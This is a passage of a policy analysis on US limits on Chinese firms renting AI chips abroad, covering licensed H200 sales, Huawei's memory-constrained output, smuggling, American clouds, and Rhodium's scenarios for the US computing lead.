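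These shares are for roughly the end of 2025, and all four sources have grown since. Huawei's expected output for 2026, the suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found and the few H200s delivered so far would bring the stock inside China to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Rentals would have to grow by nearly 80 percent that year to keep their share. They may well have grown that much, given the size of ByteDance's plans in Malaysia, but there is no public estimate.

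Losing a quarter or a third of its computing power would not stop China from training a leading model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 H200s, it used about 1 percent of the computing power that ChinaTalk finds inside China. Companies don't pool their chips, so a start-up can badly need a cluster even when the country has plenty of chips. But the main effects on the country would be fewer experiments, fewer competing models, slower service and a lower limit on the size of the largest training run.

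### H200s under license

A chip counts as a replacement for a rented one only if China would not have obtained it without limits on renting. Licensed H200s could become replacements quickly, because Nvidia can already make them and the number that reach China depends on decisions by the US and Chinese governments rather than on technology.

Under its January 2026 policy, BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies and Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips don't. The exporter has to certify that:

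- shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of what US customers have received,
- the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users,
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test chips from each shipment,
- the buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

The volume cap depends on how many H200s US customers have received. If they have received 800,000, China and Macau can have 400,000. American buyers are moving to newer chips, so the cap will probably rise slowly from now on.

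The exporter also has to list any remote users that are located in China or seven other places, or that have a parent company there. BIS could therefore learn more about who uses a licensed H200 in Beijing than it knew before November about who was using a Blackwell in Johor. The policy also favors chips inside China because the presumption of denial still applies if ByteDance wants to own the same H200s in Malaysia.

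Chinese companies appear to want far more H200s than they have received. They had reportedly ordered more than two million by January, nearly three times Nvidia's stock of 700,000, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Two million would be about twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals. Yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, a tenth of the number Beijing reportedly approved in January.

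Licenses are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so 14 companies would have to buy their full allowance to match the rentals. That could happen within a year or so if Washington and Beijing both wanted it. But Beijing is currently protecting its own chipmakers, and Washington could withdraw the licensing policy.

The sales would also have a drawback for the United States. The Institute for Progress calculates that the factory capacity needed for each exported H200 could have produced 1.7 times as much processing performance if used to make B200s instead.

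### Huawei and its memory problem

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to an Epoch AI study of whether the company can catch up with Nvidia. The 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's median for all rented chips. But Huawei would have made and sold these chips even without limits on rentals, so to replace rented chips it would have to make more than it had planned.

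For now it can't, because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch's median forecast for 2026 shows how Huawei is stretching its supply:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
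| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on how fast Chinese memory makers can expand. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent. A constant percentage would still mean more Huawei chips every year, because Nvidia's output is growing very fast.

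Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites a forecast of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. Measured by TPP, that is about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch's figure.

The chips are also worse for training than the totals suggest. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and Huawei's software is less mature, so developers get less performance from the chip. The 950PR's slower memory is tolerable when a model processes a user's prompt but a serious handicap when it generates the answer. Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system.

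Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that replacing one Blackwell takes about 4.5 to 5.1 of Huawei's Ascend 950-series chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimates four. By the newsletter's estimate, ByteDance would need between 160,000 and 185,000 Ascends to replace the 36,000 Blackwells it planned to rent in Malaysia. That is more than a tenth of Huawei's production for the year, and other Chinese companies want those chips too.

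### More smuggling

Smuggling has grown faster than any other source that researchers have measured. A company that loses its lease in Johor has more reason to buy smuggled chips, and it can pay high prices for them. Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million by early November, before BIS issued the rule.

A high price attracts smugglers, but it also suggests that they were already struggling to meet demand. The rule should make smuggling harder, because many known smugglers bought servers through companies in Southeast Asia, where most buyers now need a license. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped shipments to four countries there. Smuggled chips are less useful in a big cluster because Nvidia won't repair them, though Chinese engineers may be learning to.

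Two things could undermine this. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States itself, where buyers need no export license and can ship the chips out later. They also note reports that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An operator in Malaysia needs a license for such a sale, but one with thousands of idle chips, a bank loan and an offer from a smuggler will be under a lot of pressure to sell without it. In the short run, the rule could therefore turn some lawfully rented chips into smuggled ones. That would be worse for Washington, since nobody can switch off a chip once it is in China.

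### Smaller rentals and American clouds

Chinese companies can still rent up to 757 H100s from a data center without triggering section 744.24. To replace all the rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate this way, they would need more than 1,350 clusters of that size, in data centers that BIS doesn't regard as linked. There probably aren't enough independent operators with spare chips, and those in the five listed countries would have trouble buying more. This kind of rental could grow within weeks, but only for inference and experiments.

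American data centers are a much bigger alternative. ChinaTalk's median estimate of Chinese companies' rentals is only about 11 percent of the 9 million H100-equivalents that King considers available to rent. Most of those chips are probably in the United States, where 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

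Renting from an American cloud is the only replacement for a cluster in Johor that offers the same chips legally and without a license. A Chinese developer could move as soon as it found a provider with free capacity, and it could rent Blackwells in clusters of any size. But other customers want the same chips, and an American provider may not want the political trouble. The developer would also be betting that Congress won't pass the Remote Access Security Act.

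### Training at home and serving users abroad

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H200s in China and uses 4,000 of them to answer questions from users in Brazil and Indonesia. If it moves that work to six small clusters abroad, each below the threshold, it can use all 10,000 for training.

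The move requires no new chips in China, so a company could carry it out in months. But it helps only companies that now use computers in China to serve foreign users. ByteDance already does some of this work abroad and would have little to move. Chinese data law keeps most domestic users' questions in China, and those users account for most of the demand.

Huawei's Ascend chips may help more. Chinese companies could use them, along with the 1.5 million H20s they already own, to answer domestic users' queries, and reserve their H800s, H200s and smuggled Blackwells for training. This split suits what Huawei makes, since it designed the 950PR for inference. Companies with the fewest Nvidia chips at home would gain least, and they are often the ones that were renting abroad.

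### Who bears the cost

Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance would cost about $2.5 billion for the equivalent of 90,000 H100s. At that price, the hardware behind ChinaTalk's estimate of rentals would be worth roughly $28 billion. Nvidia and the server makers have already been paid for most of it, so they stand to lose future orders, and only if they can't sell those chips to someone else. While American cloud companies are still waiting for Blackwells, they can take the servers that would have gone to Johor. If demand for AI chips weakened, losing Chinese renters would hurt Nvidia's sales much more.

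Southeast Asian operators are more exposed because their buildings and loans are tied to one place. The region's data-center market is forecast to exceed $30 billion by 2030, according to Tan's study for the Carnegie Endowment. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, which could run more than two million H100s. That is over twice what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent worldwide. The rule may therefore affect future clusters more than existing ones.

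American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the same study. These companies are exempt from the five-country license requirement, so they could take over some of the sites and customers that local operators lose. This would reduce the harm to the region's economy, but the local operators would still lose that business.

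Washington also needs Malaysia and Singapore to keep investigating smuggling, which by ChinaTalk's median estimate supplies nearly half as many chips as renting does. If their officials decide the United States is using export controls to favor its own cloud companies, they may put less effort into those investigations.

Huawei would obviously benefit from limits on renting. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are among the companies ordering its chips, even though all three reportedly rent Nvidia chips abroad. Chinese factories can barely keep up with the orders, so a further rise in demand would at first raise Huawei's prices more than its output. Over several years, higher profits could pay for more factories.

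### The arguments for and against

Feith argues that if a shortage of chips is holding Chinese AI companies back, losing a third of their supply should hurt them. Huawei makes few chips, they are much weaker than Nvidia's, and leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said their access to computing power is limited. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire used Huawei's weakness to argue against loosening controls on direct sales. A critic can accept all this and still point to Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models despite the shortage. Scarcity also pushes developers to find methods that need fewer chips, and they often publish those methods.

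*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats export controls in general as a way to widen the gap in AI computing power, and the chip industry itself as secondary. It says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. On that view, limits on large rented clusters become more valuable every year, because smuggled chips and scattered small rentals can't add up to a cluster of a million. The forecast is the weak point, because if developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer chips, or can copy much of it by training on American models' answers, a wide gap in chips may produce only a narrow gap in models.

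Other supporters are more concerned with the next year or two than with 2030. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the view of Anthropic and many China hawks that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, and that whoever is ahead at that point could gain a decisive lead. They add that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. This is a serious argument for acting now and accepting serious drawbacks. But it depends on a sudden jump in AI progress, and if progress is gradual, the United States will have used up its leverage early. A rule that lets existing providers continue until February and leaves American data centers open is also poorly suited to an emergency expected within months.

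Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fears losing the Chinese market for good. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), he compared the policy to what happened to American telecommunications companies, which he said had been "policied out of basically the world". When Chinese developers write software for Nvidia's chips, developers elsewhere have a reason to do the same. If Chinese developers switch to Huawei, the best free models may one day run best on Huawei's hardware. The Institute for Progress replies that American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese chips, because Beijing will make its companies buy domestic chips whatever Washington does. This argument is convincing while Huawei sells everything it can make, but will be less so if Huawei ever has chips to spare.

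There is a separate case for allowing rentals while restricting sales. Patel and colleagues, who support some controls, argue that renting sends profits to American companies, lets the United States watch what Chinese labs are doing and cut them off almost instantly, and makes China slightly less eager to use its own chips. They would rather see limits on chipmaking equipment and country quotas like those in the AI Diffusion Rule. Renting does give the United States more control than it would have over an H200 in Beijing. But the monitoring is mostly theoretical, since officials had only just begun to list the countries where Chinese companies rent. Cutting off a customer also does little once its model has finished training.

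Host governments can fairly object that the rule makes a Malaysian hospital's supplier apply for a license that an American cloud company in Malaysia doesn't need. They can also say that when their operators signed contracts to rent computers to Chinese companies, doing so was lawful in Malaysia and, on the usual reading, under US law. The US government answers that it is restricting its own technology, and that several of the largest alleged smuggling schemes ran through the region. These arguments justify checking buyers there, but they are weaker grounds for exempting American companies from the same checks, particularly if Nanos and colleagues are right that most smuggled chips come from the United States.

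Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, the government restricts remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
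|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of Nvidia's argument. Suppose Huang is right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly and that a looser policy would have kept it slow. The United States would then have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, but enforcement would have given it a bigger lead in 2027. By these figures, enforcement does at least as well through 2030 even if it speeds up Chinese production. The comparison leaves out lost revenue, Chinese retaliation and everything after 2030, when a stronger Chinese chip industry would matter most.

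The enforcement scenario combines three measures, so it is weak evidence about the effect of limits on renting alone. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, ending all rentals would multiply the American lead by about 1.6, while Rhodium expects all three measures together to double it in 2027. The November rule would have a smaller effect than ending all rentals as long as Chinese customers can still use American data centers.

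Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the administration from committing to either. Beijing would keep replacing American chips in the meantime. In both scenarios, Rhodium considers it essential to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access, since Washington can't bargain over access that Chinese companies can get without its permission.
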